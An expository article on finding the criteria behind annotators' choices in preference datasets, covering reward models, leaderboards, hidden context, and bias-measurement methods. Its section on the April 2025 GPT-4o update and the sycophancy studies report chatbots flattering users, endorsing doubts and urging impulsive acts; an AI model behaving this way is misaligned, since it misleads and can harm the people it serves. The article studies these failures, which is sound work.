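# Detecting Annotator Biases in Preference Datasets with Interpretable Summaries

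## What does a preference dataset record, and what does it leave out?

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt to a language model, two candidate responses, and an annotator's judgement of which response is better. The annotator may be a paid worker, a visitor to a website or another language model. Developers use these judgements to train chatbots to produce more of what people favour, and operators of public leaderboards use them to rank chatbots.

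Annotators seldom write down the reasons for their choices, and the pairs are too long and too numerous for anyone to work out the reasons by reading them. An interpretable summary is a short list of criteria, in ordinary language, that predict the annotators' choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier et al., 2024) expresses the criteria as instructions, such as "select the more polite output". *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) describes properties of a response, such as its use of emojis, and estimates how much each one raises or lowers the response's chance of being preferred.

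### One labelled pair

A beginner asks for help building a website from scratch. One response calls the project "a fun and rewarding experience" and suggests starting with the site's purpose and audience. The other opens with "the environmental impact of your online presence" and recommends a web host that runs on renewable energy. The annotator chose the first response.

The preference label records that choice as a 1 or a 0. Movva and colleagues, who present this pair, think the annotator probably rejected the other response because sustainability had nothing to do with the request. That is plausible, but the annotator might equally have liked the encouraging tone or wanted a concrete first step, and the label would be the same in each case.

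Movva and colleagues describe how an entry comes about with a product of three probabilities:

Pr(p) · Pr(r_A, r_B | p) · Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

Here p is the prompt, r_A and r_B are the two responses, and y is the label. Somebody writes a prompt, one or more language models generate responses to it, and an annotator picks one of the responses. Any of these stages can introduce a pattern in the labels. The notation has no symbol for the annotator, and many released datasets have no column for the annotator.

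### Who labelled, and under what instructions

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is Anthropic's preference dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic hired crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, says they picked the less harmful one, so users of the data need to check whether the released labels mark the more or the less harmful response.

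Bai and colleagues let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" largely by their own intuitions. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight in training, whether the preference was mild or emphatic. Anthropic's researchers later checked labels against their own judgement and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

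Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a public website where a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024) chose pairwise votes because it is hard to set a consistent grading rubric for so many different people. The site therefore gives voters no definition of a better answer.

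PRISM was an attempt to record more. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues criticize earlier datasets for relying on choices between two responses, drawing on small or narrow groups of annotators, saying little about who those people were, and poorly documenting what values they were supposed to apply. PRISM's participants filled in a survey about their background and beliefs, then scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". These scores can show that two responses are both bad, whereas a choice shows only which one the annotator preferred. Participants also wrote comments, but on the conversation as a whole. Like the team behind Chatbot Arena, Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines for what makes a response good.

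Community Alignment, the source of the website example, comes closer to recording reasons because it includes written explanations for 44% of its comparisons (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so readers can also see where people disagreed over the same prompt.

Researchers build Reddit comparisons without annotators in the usual sense, by taking two comments under the same post and treating the one with more upvotes as the winner. Movva and colleagues used one such collection, Stanford Human Preferences, and kept a pair only if the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. Two smaller datasets that recur in this literature, AlpacaEval and MultiPref, collect several people's labels for the same pair.

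| Dataset | Who labelled | What they were asked | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, mostly US-based | Pick the more helpful response or, in a separate task, the more harmful one | Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons |
| Chatbot Arena / LMArena | Visitors to a public website | Vote for the better of two anonymous models, a tie, or "both are bad" | About 240,000 votes by January 2024; over 3 million by 2025 |
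| PRISM | 1,500 recruits, born in 75 countries | Score up to four responses on a slider | 8,011 conversations |
| AlpacaEval | Four annotators per pair | Pick the better response | Findeis and colleagues give 648 pairs |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Pick the preferred response out of four | 233,319 comparisons |
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and subject experts, four per pair | Judge which response is better, overall and on separate qualities | About 10,000 pairs |
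| Reddit comparisons | Reddit readers | Nothing; they upvoted comments | Depends on the vote threshold |

The dataset sizes are not always comparable. Chiang and colleagues list HH-RLHF at 338,704 conversations, exactly double the count in the table, presumably because they counted each response in a pair separately. The later figure for Chatbot Arena comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site. The public releases are smaller and differ in content. One log from August 2024 covers nearly 1.8 million votes. It gives the models, the time and a scrambled voter identifier for each vote, but no prompts or answers, so nobody can search it for the criteria behind the votes.

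That log also shows something a label leaves out, the standard an annotator had in mind at the time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It also rose among votes from the same identifier, so a change in who voted does not explain all of the rise (though the identifier derives from a network address, which several people may share). Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Choices between two responses thus seem more stable than judgments of whether a response is acceptable, at least over that period.

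### How developers turn labels into scores

Most uses of preference labels rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

P(A beats B) is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The scores r_A and r_B express how good A and B are, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. This function turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives A about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

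A reward model is a neural network that produces such a score for a response to a given prompt. Its developers start with arbitrary scores and adjust the network, pair by pair, to raise the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' choices. They do this by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the network scores the rejected response much higher. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a chatbot writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Bai and colleagues found that when a reward model was trained on helpfulness data alone, the probabilities predicted from its scores were close to the observed frequencies of the workers' choices. However, scores can predict choices accurately without showing what the choices depended on.

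Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a chatbot directly on chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The developers keep a frozen copy of the chatbot as a reference and train the other copy. They replace the reward model's score with β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where x is the prompt and y is a response (not the label, as above). π(y|x) is the probability of the chatbot in training writing that response, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the frozen copy, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training holds the chatbot near its starting point. Training uses these scores in the Bradley-Terry formula to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The chatbot is therefore trained directly on whatever criteria lie behind the labels, and developers have no separate reward model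 to inspect for those criteria.

A leaderboard scores models instead of single responses. Chiang and colleagues fit one score per model to all the votes, so that the differences between scores predict as closely as possible how often each model beats each of the others. Chatbot Arena shows some pairings more often because close contests need more votes to settle, so the researchers give more weight to votes on rarely shown pairings. They calculate a margin of error for each score and rank one model below another only when the two ranges do not overlap. The site used to publish Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess, and these still appear in the literature. One point in the formula above equals about 174 Elo points under the conversion that Bai and colleagues use.

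### Three things that people call bias

An example from Zhang and colleagues helps distinguish the different meanings of "bias". A user writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose secular replies win most of the comparisons in a dataset.

Annotators may have applied a criterion the developers did not intend. The developers wanted them to judge how consoling the replies were, but perhaps the secular replies happened to be longer or more confident in tone, and the annotators preferred them for that reason. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which annotators favoured assertive or grammatical answers over truthful ones. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but found in their own data that the workers still often preferred responses with web links that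 did not work.

The result may also come from demographic skew. In that case, every annotator judged the replies sincerely and by a reasonable criterion, but most of them were secular, and a different group would have produced different labels. The risk is greatest when a few people supply most of the labels. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of their data. Even PRISM, despite its breadth, leans towards white, Western and educated participants, all of whom speak English. How much this skew changes the labels depends on how differently the groups judge.

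The remaining possibility is that the models wrote hardly any religious replies, so few annotators had the chance to choose one. Zhang and colleagues found a similar shortage when they tested 21 models on everyday prompts. They sampled four responses at a time independently, as is usual, and on average only 15% of these sets contained at least one response that leaned towards traditional values. When they instead asked a model for four responses that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

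They then trained chatbots on PRISM's prompts, with an AI annotator that always favoured a given set of values. With responses generated in the usual way, fine-tuning hardly moved the chatbots towards those values: they beat their original versions in little more than half of comparisons. With the more varied responses they won around 70 to 90%. The AI annotator applied the same rule throughout, so the difference must come from the responses it had to choose between. (The same AI annotator also judged the results, which makes the exact percentages less certain than the contrast.)

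The way responses are generated can also create a pattern that looks like an annotator's opinion. The website response about renewable energy probably exists because Zhang and colleagues asked for diverse values, and a model can comply by bringing up the environment where nobody had raised it. Annotators who reject such responses will appear to dislike sustainability, even if they care about it. Instructions to the model can also hide a preference. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway participants, which means PRISM contains little evidence of how much people like long answers.

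The people who build or use a dataset have to decide whether a given criterion is a fault, because the data alone doesn't settle it. The dead links in HH-RLHF count as a fault because the workers had instructions to reward honesty. For Reddit jokes, the answer depends on the use. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt telling an AI annotator that people upvote comments for being interesting and entertaining as well as helpful. By that standard, a preference for jokes is expected, but a developer using the same comparisons to train a chatbot for medical questions would call it a bias. The original teams behind HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and PRISM chose to leave most of their standard unwritten.

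## Why do reward models and win rates not show why a response was preferred?

A win rate and a reward model's score each reduce many choices to a single number, and annotators who chose for different reasons can produce the same number.

### Two datasets with one win rate

Suppose chatbots X and Y answer the same 100 prompts, and one group of annotators always picks the longer response. X's response is longer in 60 pairs, so X wins 60 times. A second group judges the same pairs and always picks the more accurate response, and X is also more accurate in 60 pairs. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, or about 70 Elo points, so a leaderboard would show the same gap for both groups.

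The two groups could still have disagreed about nearly half the pairs. If length and accuracy are unrelated, the 100 pairs divide like this:

| | X more accurate | Y more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| X longer | 36 | 24 |
| Y longer | 24 | 16 |

The groups choose the same response in 52 pairs and opposite responses in 48. X has the same number of wins in both groups because it wins 24 of those 48 pairs when the criterion is length and the other 24 when it is accuracy.

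A chatbot trained on the first group's labels learns to write longer answers, whether or not the extra text is correct. One trained on the second group's labels is pushed towards accuracy, at least where the training process can detect differences in accuracy. Y loses 60 to 40 in both cases, so its makers cannot tell from the result whether to check its facts or make its answers longer.

### What held-out accuracy measures

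A reward model uses more information than a leaderboard because it processes the text of each response. It would give higher scores to longer responses if trained on the first group's labels, and to accurate ones if trained on the second group's. But it still produces only one number per response. If one response scores 2.1 and the other 1.7, the difference could come from length, accuracy or both.

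Developers usually check a reward model by its held-out accuracy. They set aside some labelled pairs before training and count how often the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. The same annotators labelled those pairs, so any criterion that shaped the training labels also shaped the test labels. A reward model that only measured length would get 100% on held-out pairs from the first group.

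Real annotators probably mix their criteria, in which case held-out accuracy can favour the worse reward model. Suppose annotators can tell which response is more accurate in 70 of 100 pairs and pick it, but decide by length in the other 30. A reward model that tracked accuracy perfectly and ignored length would match all of the 70 labels and, by chance, about half of the 30, for a total of about 85. A model that had also learned when annotators decide by length could match all 100. A developer who compared the two by held-out accuracy would choose the second, even though it had learned the unintended criterion.

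High accuracy on one kind of prompt can also hide what happens on another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained reward models on different parts of HH-RLHF. The one trained only on helpfulness labels agreed with the workers on 72.6% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, the best result in the experiment. The researchers then tried it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak they had one safe response and one harmful response, and the reward model scored the harmful one higher 52.4% of the time. (A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time, but its helpfulness accuracy was 49.5%, no better than a coin toss.)

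The workers who judged helpfulness were not necessarily wrong, because a harmful answer often helps the person who asked more than a refusal would. But nobody could have predicted the 52.4% from the 72.6%.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income, the instructions they were following, the day of the week or a lapse of attention. The value of a response a, written u(a, z), depends on the hidden context z. Because the dataset omits z, a reward model can learn only from p(a, b), the share of comparisons in which a beats b across all contexts.

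They proved that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule long familiar from the theory of elections:

BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all responses b

A response's Borda count is its chance of beating an alternative drawn at random, and Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by this count. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches the average in the data (apart from a small correction that stops scores from growing without limit). Raising a response's score always raises its predicted average, so the scores must rank responses in the same order as their average win rates.

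The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from a fixed list of responses, and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any response. Real training only approximates these conditions, so the theorem is best read as describing what training tends towards. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also cites Dai and Fleisig's caution that, unlike an election with a fixed set of candidates, a chatbot can write an enormous range of responses and changes while the data is being collected.

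An average of wins leaves out how much each choice mattered to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well-off. Some responses include a paragraph about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the 80% of customers who are well-off find the paragraph mildly annoying and value it at −1 point each, while the others value it at 20 points each. Its average value across all customers is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points.

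In the comparisons, though, the response without the paragraph wins 80% of the time. The fitted reward model scores it ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher, so training teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant. The fit gives the low-income students' objection to losing that information no more weight than the other students' mild annoyance.

Now suppose the paragraph is worth only 2 points to a low-income student. The average falls to −0.4, so on this measure the chatbot should leave the paragraph out. Yet every label stays the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has.

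Siththaranjan and colleagues object to treating a reward model's scores as if they measured average benefit. The learned ranking generally does match the average value if hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every response. They also don't argue that strong preferences should always carry extra weight, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

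With three or more responses, the ranking also depends on which other responses were available. If 60 annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C and another 40 rank them B, C, A, then A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. B beats C every time, so B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%. A reward model that follows the Borda count will therefore score B above A, but without C in the dataset, A would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which may not choose an option that wins every head-to-head contest.

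The 60 annotators could also get their way by misreporting. If they marked C as better than B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would lead. A developer could not tell from the scores that this had happened.

HH-RLHF is a real example of hidden context. Workers followed different instructions for its helpfulness and harmlessness data, but a reward model trained on both does not receive those instructions as input. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that such a model scored the harmful response to a jailbreak higher in 25.1% of cases. They then trained a version that produces a range of scores for each response, which is wide where the labels conflict. From these ranges they calculated how much of the variation in scores was due to the responses rather than hidden context. In one version of the method, the share due to the responses was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness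 data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

So developers can detect that something is missing from the data without knowing what it is. The ranges can also make a reward model more cautious. When the researchers used another version of the method and judged each response by the bottom of its range, the jailbreak figure fell to 13.4%, and helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. But a wide range doesn't show what the workers disagreed about. If the researchers hadn't already known about the two instructions, they would have had to read the responses with the widest ranges and guess, which is roughly what they advise developers to do.

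### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and had made other changes, including to how the chatbot used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI's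 account includes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked fine, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests combined many users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses side by side, and patterns of use into totals. OpenAI was therefore checking the update partly with the same kind of feedback it had used in training, so a chatbot that had learned to please people would be expected to do well.

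Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy yet, and it decided to launch because users had responded well. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

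The rating totals showed only that users liked the update. The testers who came closest to spotting the fault had spent time talking to the model. However, thumbs ratings are not preference pairs, and it is unknown whether a readable summary of them would have listed agreement with the user as a criterion.

### Opening the reward model

Researchers have also tried to find out what a reward model rewards by examining the model itself. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten publicly available reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text such as a word, a word fragment or a symbol, and these models have vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

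The models differed a lot, even those from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). It gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. Another model from that developer gave its highest score to "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals".

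Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those of visitors to EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the reward models' agreement with the visitors averaged 0.29, and their agreement with one another averaged 0.55. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked the entry 6,591st on average. The visitors are probably not a representative group, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not, so some gap is expected, but hardly one this large.

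The researchers suspect that names of identity groups appear unusually often in the rejected responses of harmlessness data, and that training therefore lowered the scores of the names themselves. They could not confirm this because developers document the training data of reward models poorly. They also found patterns that may not come from annotators. Reward models trained from the same language model ranked tokens slightly more alike than their benchmark results would predict. Many reward models also gave higher scores to words that are common in English, though less consistently after the researchers accounted for common words being more positive.

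Other teams have designed reward models that are easier to inspect from the start. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's dense internal numbers as a few active features, many of which people can name. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained one on the internal activity of a Llama 3 model as it processed ordinary web text. They attached it halfway up the model, discarded the layers above and trained the rest on 80,000 preference pairs. The resulting reward model, SARM, calculates its score as a weighted sum:

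r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Each z is the strength of one feature in the response, and each w is a weight learned from the preference labels. Most features are inactive for any given response, so a person can trace the response's score to a limited number of them. For example, a feature described as calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one described as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight. When the team multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature, scores rose for safe responses to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere, which is good evidence that the feature contributes to the score.

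This openness did not make the largest version of SARM less accurate. That version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, compared with 72.5 for the best of the other models the team listed in 2025. Two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2.

The feature labels call for more caution. GPT-4o wrote them from passages in which each feature was active, and some of the published passages fit their labels poorly. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but its examples include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." SARM may sometimes be rewarding a polite closing line.

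In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used preference labels to choose the features for a reward model. They ran chosen and rejected responses through a language model with a ready-made sparse autoencoder and counted how often each feature was active in the two groups. They kept the 128 features that most favoured chosen responses and the 128 that most favoured rejected ones. For a new response, they measure how strongly the language model's internal state points in each of these 256 directions and feed the results to a small network that produces the score.

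With about 1,000 labelled examples per task, SparseRM was the most accurate of the reward models tested on a truthfulness dataset and beat most of the others on two safety datasets. It trained less than 1% as many parameters as they did. SparseRM's first step shows which features are more common in chosen responses, but its final network mixes the 256 measurements together, so no feature has a fixed weight, unlike in SARM.

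### Why the model is not the data

Even a perfect explanation of a reward model would describe what the model learned, which can differ from what the annotators did. The model may have kept a tendency from its base model, as Christian and colleagues suspect. It may also have missed a criterion that applied to only a few pairs, or exaggerated one that was weak in the labels. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) measure this gap in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They built probes that use a trained chatbot's internal activity to estimate what feedback it has learned to associate with a text, then compared these estimates with the feedback used in training. In their illustration, the training data marks "precious" as a positive word, but the chatbot's internal activity suggests it has learned the opposite.

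The features may also come from data other than the preference dataset. SARM's autoencoder learned its features from web text, and GPT-4o named them using passages from a different preference dataset than the one used to set the weights. A property that mattered to the annotators but seldom varies in web text might have no feature. Training a sparse autoencoder on the responses in the preference dataset avoids part of this problem.

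Before deciding what to fix, a developer needs to know why a reward model favours long answers. If it learned this from the annotators, the developer can give them clearer instructions or correct the labels. If the tendency came from the base model, the annotators may have done nothing wrong, and collecting new labels from them could cost a lot and leave much of the problem in place. To find the source, the developer has to check whether the longer response won more often than it should have in the preference pairs.

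## How is a bias measured when the criterion is named in advance?

A developer who suspects that annotators favour long responses can count the words in both responses of every pair and check how often annotators chose the longer one. The same test works for any property that someone can name and score. Researchers usually test several properties at once, because long responses also tend to contain more lists, more examples and often more correct information.

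### Regressing the label on named properties

Write x_A for the score of response A on some property, such as its word count, or a 1 if it contains a list and a 0 if it doesn't. Write x_B for the score of response B. For each property the researcher takes the difference, d = x_A − x_B, and fits a logistic regression:

P(A is preferred) = σ(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β_K d_K)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of named properties in place of the reward model's score, and the researcher fits the weights β to the labels in the same way. A positive weight means that the response with more of that property tends to win when the two responses match on every other property in the list. For a yes-or-no property with a weight of 0.25, the response that has it has a σ(0.25) ≈ 56% chance of winning. SARM's score has the same form, but its weights describe a reward model, while these describe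 the labels directly. Pairs in which both responses score the same contribute nothing to the estimate.

The best-known use of this design is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), where Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF. The comparison covered about two dozen properties, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors of the label, though no single property shifted a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Together, the properties predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

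A researcher hardly needs a regression to measure a bias toward length alone. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues tested the rule "always pick the longer response" on three preference datasets, and it matched between about 56% and 63% of the labels. Although this agreement was modest, chatbots they trained with a reward that depended only on length made most of the gains that ordinary reward models had produced.

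*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou et al., 2024) used a similar regression on Chatbot Arena conversations to relate 29 properties of responses to the choices made by people and by 32 language models. People were less sensitive to errors than GPT-4 Turbo was. They also favoured responses that supported their own position and disliked responses in which the chatbot admitted its limits.

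All of these results depend on who scores the properties. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo generated responses that varied in assertiveness and compared the errors crowdworkers reported with those the researchers found themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the response was more assertive. A regression that used accuracy scores from such workers would attribute some of the effect of an assertive tone to accuracy.

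Obi, Pant and colleagues took their list of values from philosophy and ethics instead of from known faults. For *Value Imprint* (2024), they labelled 6,501 preferences with human values such as knowledge, justice and well-being, then trained a classifier to label three whole datasets, including HH-RLHF. Information-related values were the most common, and justice and the rights of people and animals were among the rarest. These counts measure what the data contain, not bias in the labels. If both responses in a pair express concern for justice, that concern can't explain why one won.

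### When length stands in for accuracy

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs and the longer response wins 65 of them. The developer concludes that annotators like length. Then someone checks which response in each pair is more accurate:

| | Pairs | Longer response wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is more accurate | 75 | 60 | 80% |
| Longer response is less accurate | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All pairs | 100 | 65 | 65% |

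The more accurate response wins 80% of the time in both rows. If annotators also cared about length, accurate responses would win more often when they were longer, but they don't. A regression on length alone gives length a weight of ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62. Adding accuracy reduces that weight to zero and gives accuracy a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

So these annotators need no new instructions about length. But a reward model trained on the dataset could still learn to reward length if it detects length more easily than accuracy.

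The correction worked only because somebody thought of accuracy and could measure it. It also needed the 25 pairs in which the longer response was less accurate. If the longer response had been more accurate in all 100 pairs, no regression could have separated the effect of length from the effect of accuracy.

### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

The operators of Chatbot Arena faced this problem on a leaderboard, where the aim is to score chatbots and style gets in the way. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang described their solution in *Does style matter?* (2024). They added named properties to the formula that produces the rankings:

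P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two chatbots, and the four differences are in response length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The researchers divided each difference by the two responses' total, so that 200 words against 100 counts the same as 1,000 against 500, and put all four on a common scale. They then estimated the chatbots' scores and the style weights together. Each resulting r estimates how a chatbot would do if its opponents wrote in the same style.

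Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, and none of the other three exceeded about 0.03. If two chatbots were equally good, a response one standard deviation longer would therefore win about 56% of the time. Some rankings changed noticeably. For example, GPT-4o mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

In April 2025 the site's researchers extended the method to sentiment, to adjust for votes that chatbots win by sounding cheerful. Later that year the site made the style-controlled ranking its default.

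The adjustment can also remove credit that a chatbot deserves. A longer answer sometimes wins because it covers more of the question, but the formula has no term for coverage, so it attributes part of that advantage to length. Whether the adjusted ranking is fairer than the raw one depends on how often this happens, which the votes alone don't show.

### Changing one property at a time

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by making the pairs themselves. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (touching on many points without saying anything specific about them).

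For each property, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add more of the property, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers discarded the original answers and compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

A majority vote of three people decided each pair. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the properties, and three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions were about language technology. The team then ran the same pairs through four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork collection, and through three large language models acting as AI annotators.

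The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models favored the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. For structure, the models made choices similar to people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs across all five properties, and in more than half of pairs for jargon and vagueness.

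Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the amount of a property and the choices made on these pairs. It averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people mildly disliked these properties while the reward model favoured them. The opposite signs seem more important than the difference in strength, which the researchers describe as nearly threefold.

On sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The three AI annotators (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. Replacing human annotators with one of these AI annotators could therefore introduce a bias that the people didn't have.

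The researchers then looked for the same properties in 2,500 of the pairs that had trained the reward models. When only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the controlled pairs. The two sets had different annotators and questions, and the rewrites in the controlled pairs may have made the jargon unusually obvious. Still, one would expect this pattern if technical terms in ordinary responses tend to accompany expert content and annotators were choosing the content.

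A controlled pair isolates a criterion only if the rewrite changes nothing else. In one of the paper's examples, the rewrite lengthens a short sentence on the benefits of exercise by mentioning jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels, which adds new facts and some jargon as well as words.

The human judgements are also less firm than a majority vote suggests. The researchers report 71.9% agreement on length, but the lowest possible figure is about 67%, because they count a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement. The three judges were therefore unanimous on only about one length pair in six. They were unanimous on more than half of the vagueness pairs, so the gap between people and reward models is better established there. With 100 pairs per property, each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points either way.

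### Feedback Forensics

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI annotator to measure traits such as politeness, which can't be counted the way words can. This also avoids rewriting tens of thousands of responses, which is impractical. The annotator compares both responses in an existing pair and judges which one shows more of a given trait, such as "is more polite" or "makes more confident statements". It can also answer "both" or "neither". The standard list has 40 traits, and the annotator can judge many of them in a single reading of the pair.

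The toolkit then compares these answers with the original labels. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the AI annotator picked one response over the other. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it picked the response that the annotator preferred. The next step uses Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

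The toolkit shuffles the order of the responses, so chance agreement is 0.5 and the formula simplifies:

κ = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5)

strength = κ × relevance

Suppose one response is more polite than the other in 40 of 100 pairs, and annotators preferred the politer one in 28 of those 40. Relevance is 40% and accuracy is 70%, so κ is 0.4 and strength is 0.16. Strength also equals the 28 pairs the politer response won minus the 12 it lost, divided by all 100 pairs. It ranges from −1, when the response with more of the trait loses every pair, to 1, when it wins every pair.

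Strength combines κ with relevance, which keeps rare traits from dominating the results. In a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, Findeis and colleagues found a κ of 0.70 for inappropriate language, which corresponds to an accuracy of 85%. But the trait was relevant in only about 1% of pairs, so its strength rounded to zero.

Because strength combines relevance and accuracy, a weak preference that applies to nearly every pair can have the same strength as a clear one that applies to fewer than half, so readers need all three numbers. In the same sample, the preference for longer responses had a strength of 0.16, the same as in the politeness example, but its relevance was 96% and its accuracy only about 58%.

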